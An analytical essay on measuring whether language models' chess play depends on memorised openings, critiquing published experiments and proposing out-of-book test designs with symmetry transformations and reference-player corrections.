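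GPT-5 lost an average of 299 centipawns per random board at moderate reasoning. Illegal moves account for only about 122 of these, and the rest came from bad legal moves. The standard deviation was 428, close to the 458 it would have been if every answer had lost either nothing or the full 1,000, with the same average. The model therefore seems to have played acceptably on most of the random boards and disastrously on perhaps a quarter to a third of them. Pleiss and colleagues compare the average to giving away a knight or bishop on every move, which is misleading because the losses were so uneven.

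### Does reasoning widen the gap?

Pleiss and colleagues report that reasoning helps in every class but widens the relative gap between familiar and unfamiliar positions, and they conclude that it mainly amplifies what a model has memorised. However, whether the gap widens depends on how one measures it.

| GPT-5 | Minimal reasoning | Moderate reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in common openings | 51 | 12 |
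| Loss on random boards | 846 | 299 |
| Ratio of the two losses | 16 | 25 |
| Difference between them | 795 | 287 |

With more reasoning, the loss fell by 77% in the openings and by 65% on the random boards, so the ratio of random-board loss to opening loss rose. But in centipawns, the loss fell by 40 in the openings and by 547 on the random boards, which shrank the difference between them by almost two thirds.

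The ratio is a poor guide here, partly because of the 1,000-centipawn cap. At minimal reasoning, GPT-5 lost 51 centipawns in the openings, so its ratio could not have gone above about 19 even if it had failed on every random board. At moderate reasoning the limit was about 85, so some of the increase in the ratio was possible only because the model had become so much better at openings.

The ratio is also unstable because it divides by a very small number. A single illegal move among 500 openings adds 2 centipawns to the average. The models gave each move in two notations, and when Pleiss and colleagues scored the other notation as a check, GPT-5's loss in the openings at moderate reasoning fell from 11.7 centipawns to 9.3. Its loss on random boards hardly changed, so the ratio rose from 25 to 31.

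The ratio is also misleading for comparing models. Gemini 3 Flash lost fewer centipawns than Claude Opus 4.6 in all three classes but has a worse ratio, about 52 compared with Claude's 24. Leela Chess Zero made no illegal moves and lost only 54 centipawns on the random boards, yet its ratio of about 14 is close to GPT-5's at minimal reasoning. GPT-3.5 has the best ratio, about 1.5, because it played openings very badly too. Requiring models to beat random play in familiar positions excludes GPT-3.5 but doesn't make the ratio a fair comparison of the others.

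Nor does the gap widen everywhere. Between the openings and the positions after random moves, GPT-5's ratio fell from about 9.6 to 6.2 as reasoning increased. And if one leaves out illegal moves, using the figures from the second notation, the ratio between random boards and openings is about 20 at both settings. (That comparison has its own flaw. GPT-5 found legal moves on 35% of the random boards at minimal reasoning and 88% at moderate, so the two averages cover different boards.)

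The difference has weaknesses too. It depends almost entirely on the random boards, where losses are large, and it would shrink if a model simply got worse at openings. The loss in strange positions, which fell from 846 to 299, is a more useful guide than either summary to how a model will cope with them.

The argument about efficiency has a similar problem. GPT-5 at moderate reasoning used an average of 3,426 tokens on an opening, 11,800 on a position after random moves and 16,953 on a random board. Pleiss and colleagues divided the percentage improvement in each class by the number of tokens in thousands:

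- common openings: 77.24 / 3.43 = 22.5% per 1,000 tokens
- after random moves: 85.3 / 11.80 = 7.2%
- random boards: 64.69 / 16.95 = 3.8%

They read the decline as a sign that reasoning becomes less effective without relevant experience. But improvement can't exceed 100%, so even if GPT-5 had played perfectly on every random board with the same number of tokens, it would have scored only 5.9% per 1,000 tokens, far below its score for the openings. Measured in centipawns, GPT-5 did better on the random boards, saving about 32 per 1,000 tokens compared with about 12 in the openings. GPT-5 does work longer on unfamiliar positions, as the human specialists did when they had to consider more moves outside their own openings.

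### Is progress slowing?

Pleiss and colleagues also compare generations of OpenAI's models. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, the average loss fell by 70% in common openings, 11% after random moves and 6% on random boards. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, it had fallen by 71%, 35% and 9%. Pleiss and colleagues suggest that new generations add much more to what models can recall than to what they can work out.

These figures are for GPT-5 at minimal reasoning. That choice is defensible, because GPT-4o has no reasoning setting and minimal reasoning is the closest match. But training models to reason at length was one of the main changes between the two, so the comparison leaves out much of the progress it is meant to measure. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5's losses were 93%, 87% and 67% lower than GPT-4o's. The smallest reduction was still on the random boards, but it was 67% rather than 6%.

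### Claude's unfinished answers

A limit on answer length complicates Claude's result on the random boards. Anthropic's interface requires users to set such a limit, and Pleiss and colleagues chose 1,024 tokens. Claude reached it on 200 of the 500 random boards, in one position after random moves and in none of the openings. Its answers stopped there, usually before it had given a move, and the researchers scored any answer without a legal move as an illegal move.

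Pleiss and colleagues justify counting truncated answers as illegal moves by noting that the prompt asked for only a short structured answer. All the truncated answers began with free-form working, contrary to the instructions, while a typical complete answer took only 119 tokens. Without the truncated answers, Claude's rate of illegal moves on random boards drops from 72.0% to 54.3%. They warn against treating the lower figure as Claude's true rate, since the boards on which it ran out of space were not a random sample and may well have been the hardest.

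Their defence justifies counting the truncated answers as failures to follow instructions, but not as evidence that Claude can't apply the rules of chess. By these figures, about 197 of Claude's 360 recorded illegal moves on random boards were truncated answers. If Claude had finished all 200 truncated answers, its illegal-move rate could have been from about 33% to 73%. Even 33% is well above its 2% in the openings, so the cut-off exaggerates the decline but doesn't account for all of it.

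With extended thinking switched off, Claude began to work through the position in its answer on two in five boards with randomly placed pieces, but never in the openings. The test penalised these answers, which were truncated, but they suggest that Claude recognises when it needs to calculate.

### No human has played these positions

Pleiss and colleagues did not have people play the 1,500 positions, which they say limits what the centipawn results can show. They say the decline in move quality is consistent with a failure to generalise, but accept that it could partly reflect the difficulty anyone would have with a new position.

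They are more confident about the rules. They argue that a person who knows the rules should get slower on a strange board without making more illegal moves, and they cite an experiment by Reingold and Sheridan in which both experts and novices had error rates under 1% when spotting double checks, even when unfamiliar letters replaced the usual piece symbols. The experiment makes the claim about humans plausible but doesn't test it, because the task was much simpler than finding a legal move on a crowded random board and changed how the pieces looked rather than where they stood.

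The paper answers the objection that the classes differ in more than familiarity by pointing out that models already do worse in the middle class, where the boards still resemble openings, so extreme strangeness can't be the whole explanation. This argument holds for GPT-5's move quality at both reasoning settings. It holds for illegal moves only at minimal reasoning, since GPT-5 made none in the middle class at moderate reasoning. The paper also notes that the decline appears in both output notations and persists after a large increase in reasoning. At moderate reasoning, however, almost all the remaining illegal moves come from the problem with check.

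The input format is harder to dismiss as an explanation. A FEN string for a common opening contains sequences that a model may have seen many times, while one for a random board may break into unfamiliar tokens that could be harder to read. Pleiss and colleagues answer that a system with robust general ability should be able to read the string character by character. Perhaps it should, but a model that couldn't would be failing at reading the board rather than at chess, and they didn't test other ways of presenting the board. Dynomight's trick of having GPT-4o repeat the earlier moves couldn't help here, because a random board has no earlier moves.

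Pleiss and colleagues describe their finding as an association between estimated familiarity and performance, and don't claim to have shown that unfamiliarity causes the decline.

### Whole games: an early surprise

Whole games test models in more natural positions. Slatton (2023) reported that GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct played at about 1800 Elo. It readily beat a level of Stockfish that he put at 1700, lost respectably to one at 2000, and never attempted an illegal move. Earlier, he had been unable to get GPT-4 to play even at a 1000 level, and it lost badly to an engine that looked only one ply ahead. Carlini also saw no illegal moves among at least a few thousand played by GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct.

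Carlini's prompt began with a header for a game between Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen, though he thought the names and ratings made little difference.

A year later, most other language models were still very poor at chess. Willison recounts that Dynomight played 13 models against Stockfish's lowest level, and only GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct did well. *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess by dynomight* lists the explanations Dynomight first considered: training models to follow instructions might destroy their ability to play chess, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct might have been trained on more chess games, its architecture might matter, or other training data might crowd out chess.

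GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct now has a rating of 1643 from 118 games on *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, and is still the best model there that doesn't reason before it moves. GPT-3.5-turbo, the chat model from the same family, is at −500 (the scale has no minimum). This gap of some 2,100 points is a reason not to generalise from one prompt or one version to what language models can do.

### Playing against random moves

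In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) had more than 50 models play 30 games each as Black against an opponent that chose legal moves at random. At each turn, a model could ask to see the board, ask for a list of legal moves, or make a move. It received no record of earlier moves.

A random opponent takes the game out of book within a few moves, so Kolasani and colleagues ran a kind of out-of-book test, although they didn't design it as one. The list of legal moves removes much of the problem of rule-breaking, as Pleiss and colleagues suggest future work should do.

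Only models trained to reason scored above 50%. They won 45.4% of their games on average, while the others won 0.7%. OpenAI's o3 won all 30 of its games at medium reasoning. The models not trained to reason mostly failed because they couldn't follow the procedure for making a move. This ended 71.9% of their games. Some followed the procedure and still couldn't win. Qwen2.5-Max drew 96.7% of its games against an opponent that gives its pieces away, and its games ran on average almost to the limit of 100 moves a side.

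These results measure whether a model can beat a helpless opponent, which is a low standard of chess. Kolasani and colleagues therefore had the best models play the engine Dragon 1 at several strengths. They estimated o3's Chess.com rating at low reasoning as 758, slightly above the average player there. On the Lichess-based leaderboard, o3 is rated 1334. The two scales have different pools of players, and the model gets different information and probably does different amounts of reasoning in the two tests, so the gap doesn't show that either rating is wrong.

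More reasoning also went with far fewer blunders in games that had left the book almost immediately. A move counted as a blunder if it cut the player's estimated chance of winning by at least 30 percentage points. GPT-4.1-mini, which doesn't reason, blundered on 31.3% of its moves, while o4-mini blundered on 11.2% at low reasoning and 4.2% at medium.

Kolasani and colleagues say that playing live games reduces the role of memorisation, because the positions aren't fixed in advance and can't all be in the training data. The models could still reuse patterns from similar positions, as could the chess networks of Ruoss and colleagues.

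### Public tournaments

Google and its data-science site Kaggle launched Game Arena in 2025, where general models played each other. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* describes a knockout exhibition between eight models and a separate ranking that would be based on more than a hundred games between every pair. Chessdom, quoting the organisers, reports 40 or more games per pair. The models received only text, had no tools and got no help in avoiding illegal moves. OpenAI's o3 won the exhibition.

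The Spectator's columnist called the standard of play "woeful", but noted that most games ended in checkmate rather than disqualification for illegal moves. Almost all the games began with the Sicilian Defence, 1.e4 c5, presumably because people write about it so much. The models were probably recalling the opening, but that isn't evidence of how they chose their moves in the rest of the game.

Those impressions went out of date quickly. In September 2025, Saplin wrote in *Can LLMs Play Chess?* that GPT-5 could beat an average Chess.com player. Game Arena has also moved beyond chess. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* describes the addition of poker and early 2026 rankings for the social deduction game Werewolf.

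### The newest models

By mid-November 2026, the best general models on *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* were playing at least as well as strong club players.

| Model | Rating | 95% interval | Games | Moves legal at first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium reasoning | 2243 | 2038–2449 | 13 | 99.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high reasoning | 1996 | 1895–2096 | 61 | 99.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high reasoning | 1867 | 1637–2098 | 11 | 98.2% |
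| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | 1643 | 1545–1741 | 118 | 99.6% |

The leaderboard converts Gemini's rating to about 2130 on the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation, which would put it among Chassy and Gobet's candidate masters. The top three models' intervals are wide and overlap, so their order is uncertain. The models receive more help than in the three-class experiment, including a drawing of the board, the moves so far and a second chance after an illegal move.

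The newest models' ratings are too high to come from memorised openings alone. Candidate masters follow opening theory for about eight moves a side. A model that knew those moves perfectly and then played at random would lose almost every game to the leaderboard's engines, so the newest models must be playing well in positions that no opening book contains.

The legality figures also limit how badly rule-following can deteriorate in ordinary games. If a game lasts 40 moves a side, the first eight are book moves, and GPT-6 Astra makes all its illegal attempts after that, its rate of illegal attempts after leaving the book would still be only about 0.6%. For Claude Fable 5.2, the rate would be a little over 2%. GPT-5's 12% on random boards is therefore a bad guide to how often a current model attempts illegal moves after leaving the book in a normal game, where the side to move is seldom in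 check.

None of these whole-game sources reports separately how well a model plays before and after the exit point. The leaderboard and Game Arena give results for complete games, and the blunder rates of Kolasani and colleagues are averages over all of a model's moves. Pleiss and colleagues compare familiar with unfamiliar positions, but they take the two sets from separate collections and never follow a game out of its opening. A model could be rated 2000 whether it played its book moves like a grandmaster and the rest at 1900, or played equally well throughout.

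## Can a position be made unfamiliar without making it harder?

Testers can make a chess position look unfamiliar without making it harder by using the board's symmetries, for example by swapping the colours and flipping the board. The model then gets a different FEN string but the same chess problem, so the difficulty of the chess can't explain a drop in its performance. Pleiss and colleagues couldn't rule out difficulty as an explanation for their random boards, on which even Leela Chess Zero lost more centipawns than in the openings.

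### Changes that leave the game the same

To swap the colours, a tester moves every piece to the opposite rank on the same file (a piece on e1 goes to e8), changes its colour, gives the turn to the other side and exchanges the two sides' castling rights. The rules treat White and Black alike, so the new position is always exactly equivalent to the original. Black's best move becomes White's best move on the matching squares, and an evaluation from White's side keeps its size but changes its sign.

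A left-right mirror swaps the a-file with the h-file, the b-file with the g-file and so on. Pawns still move in the right direction, but the kings now start on the d-file, where the standard castling rules don't apply. The mirrored position is therefore equivalent to the original only if neither side can still castle. Chess960's castling rules wouldn't fix this, because they always put the king on the c-file or the g-file, while the mirror image of kingside castling would put White's king on b1.

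Turning the board by 180 degrees without changing the colours moves a piece on e1 to d8 and makes the pawns face the wrong way, so the new position is equivalent to the original only if there are no pawns or castling rights.

The position below comes from a test set that Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) used on language models in *Beyond Accuracy*. Neither side can castle, so swapping the colours or mirroring the board gives an exactly equivalent position.

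| Version | FEN |
|---|---|
| Original | `4q2r/2pbnpnp/pr2k3/1pP4N/N3p1Pp/P1P1P2B/R4R2/2BK4 b - - 1 32` |
| Colours swapped | `2bk4/r4r2/p1p1p2b/n3P1pP/1Pp4n/PR2K3/2PBNPNP/4Q2R w - - 1 32` |
| Left-right mirror | `r2q4/pnpnbp2/3k2rp/N4Pp1/pP1p3N/B2P1P1P/2R4R/4KB2 b - - 1 32` |
| Both changes | `4kb2/2r4r/b2p1p1p/Pp1P3n/n4pP1/3K2RP/PNPNBP2/R2Q4 w - - 1 32` |

Making both changes is the same as turning the board by 180 degrees and exchanging the colours, which preserves the game exactly, even with pawns on the board. Turning this board without exchanging the colours would change the game, because three black pawns that haven't moved yet would land on White's second rank, one step from promotion.

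### Even engines are slightly inconsistent

A player who understood chess perfectly would evaluate all equivalent versions of a position alike. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tested how close Leela Chess Zero comes to this. They swapped the colours in 400,000 positions from a game database and compared Leela's evaluations, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The evaluation changed by more than 0.05 in 0.4% of the positions and by more than 0.5 in fewer than 0.01%.

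Leela did worse on 200,000 artificial positions without pawns, which Fluri and colleagues rotated and reflected. Its evaluations of different versions of the same position differed by more than 0.05 for 20.2% of the positions and by more than 0.5 for 0.09%. Part of the increase in disagreement comes from the method, since each position had seven transformed versions and the researchers recorded the largest disagreement.

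Letting Leela search eight times as many positions cut the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. Hu and colleagues describe a replication study in which Stockfish's inconsistencies also faded as it searched deeper, and eventually disappeared in every position. Small disagreements are therefore normal for a player that searches only briefly, but large ones should be rare.

### Six language models on transformed boards

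Large disagreements are common for language models. Hu and colleagues gave six models 500 pairs of positions for each transformation and asked for an evaluation in centipawns from White's side. They also tested a change of format by describing positions in plain English instead of FEN. The models never had to choose a move, so the study doesn't measure how well they play.

The table shows how often a model's two evaluations were within 300 centipawns of each other, after allowing for the change of sign when the colours are swapped. That margin is roughly the value of a knight or bishop.

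| Model | Colours swapped | Left-right mirror | Rotated | FEN and plain English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 71.0% | 73.2% | 2.8% | 97.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.4% | 65.2% | 3.2% | 94.4% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 77.4% | 76.0% | 1.6% | 93.0% |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 50.0% | 71.0% | 9.0% | 88.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 34.0% | 42.8% | 10.6% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.2% | 27.2% | 3.6% | 59.8% |

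These percentages count refusals, failed calls and claims of a forced mate as failures. This makes Kimi's results worse, because many of its calls failed for technical reasons. The researchers ran the tests in late 2025. All the models except Gemini answered without reasoning first, a setting that made other models play very badly in the experiment by Pleiss and colleagues.

The position in the FEN table is an example of a failure. Stockfish evaluated the original at −447 and the colour-swapped version at +425. Claude answered −450 both times, which was almost exactly right for the original but gave the wrong side the advantage in the swapped version. The common mistake of reporting scores from the perspective of the side to move doesn't explain the error, because it would have produced a positive number both times.

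Every model failed on nearly all the rotated boards. The prompt included an instruction to reject illegal positions, and the models declined to evaluate about 46% of the rotated boards, compared with 12% of the same boards before rotation. In 818 of these answers, the model wrote that one side had more than one king, although every board had exactly one of each colour.

The models were evidently misreading the FEN strings. A FEN string lists the board from Black's side to White's, so in ordinary games the black king usually appears near the beginning and the white king near the end. In 444 of the 500 rotated positions, the white king stood on one of the first two ranks listed. The colour swap keeps the usual layout, which may be why the models handled it much better. A tester could test this explanation by rotating boards without pawns and then exchanging the colours, which would restore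 the usual layout.

### Two misleading numbers for GPT-5.1

In the study, GPT-5.1's average error of 362 centipawns and its average rotation gap of 2,531 measure different things, so they don't show that rotation made its error seven times larger. The error is how far its evaluations were from Stockfish's, averaged over five sets of untransformed positions. The rotation gap is how far its evaluations of the original and rotated boards were from each other. Hu and colleagues don't report how far its evaluations of the rotated boards were from Stockfish's, which is the figure needed for a comparison with 362.

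The gap also doesn't show that GPT-5.1 was less stable than the other models. The average includes only pairs in which a model gave two ordinary scores. GPT-5.1 did so for 366 of the 500 rotated pairs, and in 352 of those the scores were more than 300 centipawns apart. DeepSeek's average gap was only 997 centipawns, but it covers only 32 pairs, because DeepSeek refused or claimed a forced mate in all the others. The averages therefore exclude DeepSeek's worst failures but include most of GPT-5.1's.

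Which model is most stable depends on the measure. Excluding rotation, GPT-5.1 had the smallest average gap, at 186 centipawns, just ahead of Claude at 194, but DeepSeek gave consistent answers to more colour-swapped and mirrored pairs than either.

Castling also makes some of the pairs inexact. The transformation removed castling rights in 349 of the 500 mirrored pairs and 223 of the rotated pairs. The researchers kept a pair only if a short Stockfish search put the two evaluations within 80 centipawns of each other. Since they allowed the models a margin of 300 centipawns, lost castling rights can't explain most of the failures. A stricter test would use only positions in which neither side has castling rights.

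### Consistency is not the same as skill

Consistency alone doesn't show that a model is good at chess. A model with no skill at chess could be perfectly consistent under all these transformations by answering "0" to every question. Consistency tests can expose a weakness, but a tester also has to measure how well the model does on each version.

The study is also limited as an out-of-book test because both the original and the transformed positions were out of book. Hu and colleagues took the original positions for the colour swap, the mirror and the rotation from games of random moves so that the models wouldn't have seen them. A model that had memorised every opening would have had little chance to use that knowledge in either version.

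For an out-of-book test, the original should be a well-known opening. Both sides can usually still castle then, so swapping the colours is the only exact transformation. In the Ruy López, 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5, Black is to move. After the swap, White has a pawn on e4 and a knight on c3, Black has a pawn on e5, a knight on f6 and a bishop on b4, and White is to move. A game can reach this position by 1.e3 e5 2.e4 Nf6 3.Nc3 Bb4, in which White wastes a move by advancing the e-pawn in two steps. Few games reach it, but White's choice is exactly as hard as Black's in the Ruy López. The move 4.a3 is the counterpart of the Morphy Defence, 3...a6, and should lose the same few centipawns.

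The tester could give the model both positions as FEN strings, ask for a move in each, and compare the average centipawn loss over many such pairs. FEN leaves out the move history, including White's wasted move, which might lead the model to imitate a weak player.

The swapped positions might still be partly familiar, because players sometimes reach reversed openings. After 1.c4 e5, for instance, the pawns stand as they do in a colour-swapped Sicilian Defence, except that it is White's turn. A tester would have to look up how often each swapped position occurs. A model might also detect the swap, reverse it and retrieve the usual reply. So good play in the swapped positions wouldn't rule out memory, but a clear drop would be hard to attribute to the difficulty of the positions.

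### Changing only the order of the moves

A model that receives games as move lists can also be tested on the same position reached through a different order of moves, which players call a transposition. The Ruy López usually arises from 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5, but 1.Nf3 Nc6 2.e4 e5 3.Bb5 leads to the same position. The moves in the rarer order are also sensible, and both lists have five plies.

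The proposed test would collect many positions with one common and one rare move order, give the model each list separately, and ask for the next move. The result is

drop = average loss after rare orders − average loss after common orders

Since the positions are identical, neither their difficulty nor the number of good moves available can produce a drop.

Carlini's experiment with absurd games used the same principle, but GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct may have played worse after them because it was imitating weak players. Using rare move orders from games between strong players would largely remove that explanation. The tester should also ask the model where the pieces are after each list of moves, since an unusual order might make it lose track of the board.

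The frequency of each move order has to come from a database of complete games, because a search by position combines all the move orders that reach it. The prompt mustn't include a diagram or a FEN string, since the model could then ignore the moves.

If models play worse on the transposition test while still tracking the pieces correctly, that would suggest that part of their skill depends on the exact sequence of moves. If they play equally well, the test can't show whether they are calculating their moves or recognising the position and recalling an answer, as a program with a Polyglot book does.

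### Swapping the knights and bishops

An older approach changes the starting position and tests whether a model can still apply the rules. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) did this with four models, including GPT-4. Chess was one of 11 tasks with altered conditions, which also included arithmetic in unusual number bases.

The chess task was to judge whether a four-move opening was legal. In the altered version, the knights and bishops swapped starting squares, so White could begin with 1.Ng3 but not with 1.Nf3. This setup is a starting position in Chess960, which *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* later used to test a chess network's play. Wu and colleagues generated 400 openings by program, half legal only in the standard setup and half only in the altered one, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

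When told to think step by step, GPT-4 judged 87.8% of the openings correctly in the standard setup and 53.6% in the altered one. Without that instruction, it scored 73.8% and 50.0%. The other models scored about 60% or lower even in the standard setup, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

To check that the models had understood the change, the researchers asked where the knights and bishops started, and GPT-4 answered correctly every time. Its score also shows that it didn't simply ignore the new setup. Every opening was legal in only one of the two arrangements, so if GPT-4 had kept judging by the standard setup, it would have scored only 12% on the altered cases, getting right just the ones it normally got wrong. It did much better than that, but only slightly better than the 50% it would have scored by calling every opening illegal.

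The result is good evidence that GPT-4's ability to judge whether a move was legal in 2023 depended on the usual starting position. We can infer little from it about current models, which rarely attempt illegal moves in ordinary games.

A few examples can also raise a low score on an altered task. In the arithmetic task, GPT-4 solved 38.6% of two-digit additions in base 9 when it worked step by step without examples. With 16 worked examples in the prompt, it solved 88.4%, which closed most of the gap with base 10, where it solved nearly all of them.

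### Do altered tasks demand extra skills?

Wu and colleagues accept that an altered task may be harder in itself. Adding in base 11, for example, requires an extra digit. In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) raised the related objection that a model may have the skill being tested but fail because the altered task also requires a different skill.

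Webb and colleagues used the example of letter puzzles with a shuffled alphabet. If the alphabet begins x, y, l, k, w, then changing "x y l k" to "x y l w" replaces the last letter with the next one in the list. The solver has to apply the same rule to another group of letters. Other researchers had found that GPT-3 and GPT-4 did badly on such puzzles and took this as a sign that the models relied on familiar material. Webb and colleagues suspected that the models had trouble with counting instead, because the solver has to find each letter's place in an unfamiliar list.

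GPT-4 alone did worse than human participants, but a version that could write and run code did about as well as they did. That version used code only to find the positions of the letters and worked out the rule without it.

That supports their explanation, but the two versions differed in more than the ability to count. The researchers told GPT-4 alone to give only the answer, while the version with code usually also wrote out long working. Some of its improvement may have come from the extra reasoning. They also tested the version with code on only 120 puzzles, against 600 for GPT-4 alone. A third version that could write out its working but couldn't run code would have separated the effects of reasoning and code.

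The objection also applies to the swapped knights and bishops. Naming the new starting squares is easier than tracking the pieces through four moves, so GPT-4 could pass the comprehension check and still lose track of where they are. Showing it the board after every move would make tracking unnecessary. If its score then rose to the level of the standard setup, the problem would have been tracking the pieces rather than applying the rules.

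Board symmetries avoid part of this problem because the model doesn't have to learn a new setup or rule. They can still make the position harder to read, as the complaints about extra kings show. Hu and colleagues tried plain-English descriptions only on ordinary positions, but they would also be useful for rotated ones. If a model failed on a rotated board given as a FEN string but evaluated it correctly when told that the white king was on d8, it would have failed because it misread the notation, not because it misunderstood the chess.

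## How should an out-of-book test of an AI system be built?

An out-of-book test should give the same positions to the model and to a player with no memorised openings, because part of any drop after the exit point is unrelated to memory. The tester also has to match the familiar and unfamiliar positions, score legality separately from move quality, and use enough positions to detect a drop of realistic size.

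### What a drop is made of

When a model plays worse after the exit point, the drop can have four parts:

observed drop = lost recall + added difficulty + format effects + selection

The test is meant to measure the effect of lost recall, when the model no longer has a remembered move to play, but three other factors can also affect the result. Added difficulty is how much harder the later positions would be for any player. Format effects arise when the text describing the position is harder to read, as an unusual FEN string may be. Selection is the effect of how positions ended up in the "before" and "after" groups.

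In a real game, players don't leave the book at random points. Weaker players tend to leave sooner, so they are overrepresented in positions just after an early exit. Some players leave by making a mistake and start the rest of the game at a disadvantage. Others leave with a prepared surprise, which makes the next few moves hard for the opponent but not for the player who prepared it.

Scoring can also introduce selection bias. Suppose a tester counts every move found in the database as "before" and every other move as "after". Because book moves are mostly good, many of the mistakes end up in the second group. Measured move quality would then drop even for a player who had memorised nothing. The tester should instead sort moves by how familiar the position was before the player moved, regardless of the move chosen.

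The simplest remedy is for the tester to choose the positions and give each one to the model as a separate problem. This removes most of the selection effect, but it no longer measures whether a model can steer a game towards positions it knows.

The plus signs in the formula are a simplification, because memory may help more in hard positions than in easy ones. *BenchChecker* (2026), a study of software bug-fixing tests for language models, estimated the effect of test material leaking into training data. On one set of tasks, the leading systems' success rates dropped by about 40% on medium-difficulty bugs and 20% on easy ones. A chess test built from easy openings may therefore understate how much memory helps in sharper lines.

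### Subtract a reference player's drop

A reference player is one with no memorised book. If it plays the same positions as the model, its own drop shows how much harder the unfamiliar ones are. The correction is

corrected drop = (model after − model before) − (reference after − reference before)

where each term is an average centipawn loss. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Player | Loss before exit | Loss after exit | Rise |
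|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 20 | 95 | 75 |
| Reference player | 60 | 90 | 30 |

The corrected drop is 75 − 30 = 45 centipawns. If there are no format effects, this estimates how much memory reduced the model's loss per move in the openings, from about 65 centipawns without memory to 20 with it.

Economists call this calculation difference-in-differences. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) applies it to language models by comparing two changes in performance over the course of training, one on texts the model has been trained on and one on texts it hasn't.

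The correction assumes that the reference player has no book and, more importantly, that the extra difficulty adds the same number of centipawns to both players' loss. The second assumption would be false if, for example, the unfamiliar positions were full of tactics. An engine handles tactics easily, so its loss would barely rise, and the correction would count the model's weakness at calculation as lost memory.

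A reference player of the wrong strength also makes the correction unreliable. Suppose the reference were a strong engine that lost 10 centipawns before the exit and 20 after. Subtracting the engine's increase gives a corrected drop of 65. But the engine's loss doubled, and if difficulty multiplies errors instead of adding to them, a model that loses 95 after the exit would have lost 47.5 before it without memory. Memory would then have reduced the model's loss before the exit by only 27.5. With the reference player in the table, whose loss rose by half, the same reasoning gives about 43, close to the 45 found by subtraction.

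*When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (Roth and Sant'Anna, 2020) shows that the correction holds on every scale essentially only in two cases, or a mixture of them. Without the effect being studied, either the two groups would have had the same distribution of results, or neither group's results would have changed. Positions do get harder, which rules out the second case, so the tester's best option is a reference player that resembles the model but lacks its memory.

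The three-class experiment by Pleiss and colleagues shows how much the choice of reference player can matter. At moderate reasoning, GPT-5's average loss was 287 centipawns higher on the random boards than in the openings. Leela Chess Zero's was 50 higher, and subtracting that would leave GPT-5 with a drop of 237. A random mover lost about 100 in the openings and, judging by the models that played at its level, around 500 on the random boards. Subtracting that rise of about 400 would turn GPT-5's drop into a gain. Neither is a suitable reference player, because Leela is far too strong and the random mover is far too weak.

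The tester should match the reference player's strength to the model's on a separate set of unfamiliar positions, because in familiar openings memory would make the model look stronger than it is. Stockfish without a book, at one of its reduced skill levels, is easy to set up as the reference player. But its mistakes come from artificial noise and may not resemble a language model's, so a second reference player of another kind is a useful check. It could be a small network trained on games that exclude the test openings, or a group of people who know the rules but little opening theory.

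Another drawback of Leela is that it has seen the common openings many times during its self-play training. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes the same weakness in tests for leaked benchmark questions, where a control matched for difficulty works only if the reference models haven't seen the questions either.

It is better to compare a system with several reference players than with one. In *ConStat*, Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024) gave 20 language models both a well-known benchmark and a similar new one, then fitted a curve that predicts a model's score on the well-known benchmark from its score on the new one. In their illustration, a model that scores 60% on the new benchmark should score 37% on the well-known one but scores 72%, an excess of 35 points. When they tried the method on models they had deliberately trained on test material, it detected 98% of those whose inflated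 scores didn't carry over to new questions.

A chess tester could draw such a curve from Stockfish's skill levels by plotting loss in unfamiliar positions against loss in openings. The tester would then not have to assume that difficulty adds the same amount to every player's loss.

### Fix the exit point before testing

The tester should define familiarity by how often a position occurs in a named database. Pleiss and colleagues chose a threshold of 1,000 games after finding that 100 included positions few people had studied and 10,000 left too few positions. Neither finding shows which positions a model has memorised, so the tester should try several thresholds.

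Sensible thresholds would be 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 games. If memory causes the drop, the model's loss should rise fairly steadily as the count falls. A drop that appears at one threshold and vanishes at the next is more likely to be due to chance. The unfamiliar positions should be missing from both a large collection of ordinary online games and a database of masters' games.

The count should include every occurrence of the position, whatever moves led to it, because a game can leave the book and later return to it by transposition.

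### Leave the book with a rare but sensible move

From each common opening position, the tester can create an in-book position by playing a popular move and an out-of-book position by playing a rare move that an engine rates nearly as good. The model then has to reply in both. Because the tester chooses when the game leaves book, the timing doesn't depend on either player's skill.

After the first four moves of Gukesh's Petroff Defence game against Sindarov, for example, the popular branch would be 5.Nbd2 and the rare one would be 5.Be2, which Gukesh played. Both positions arise after nine plies, with the same pieces on the board and Black to move.

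The rare move should worsen its player's position by no more than about 30 centipawns. A worse move would give the model an advantage and change the difficulty of its task. It might also lead the model to imitate weak players.

A single rare move doesn't take the game far from known patterns. The tester can extend both branches by two, six and ten plies, using book moves in one and engine moves in the other, and test the model at each stage. A large drop in performance right after the game leaves book suggests that the model depended on particular sequences. A drop that grows slowly could occur because the positions are becoming less familiar or because they are becoming harder, and the reference player's results help to tell which.

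### Match the positions

Even sibling positions can differ in difficulty. In the Petroff example, 5.Nbd2 offers an exchange of knights and 5.Be2 doesn't, so Black faces a different kind of decision. The tester should therefore generate more pairs than needed and keep those that match on several features. Reasonable starting tolerances are:

- **Checks:** the side to move is in check in both positions or in neither.
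- **Material:** each side's total differs by at most one pawn between the two positions.
- **Legal moves:** the number available differs by at most three.
- **Evaluation:** the engine's scores differ by at most 20 centipawns.
- **Good moves:** the number of moves within 30 centipawns of the best one differs by at most one.

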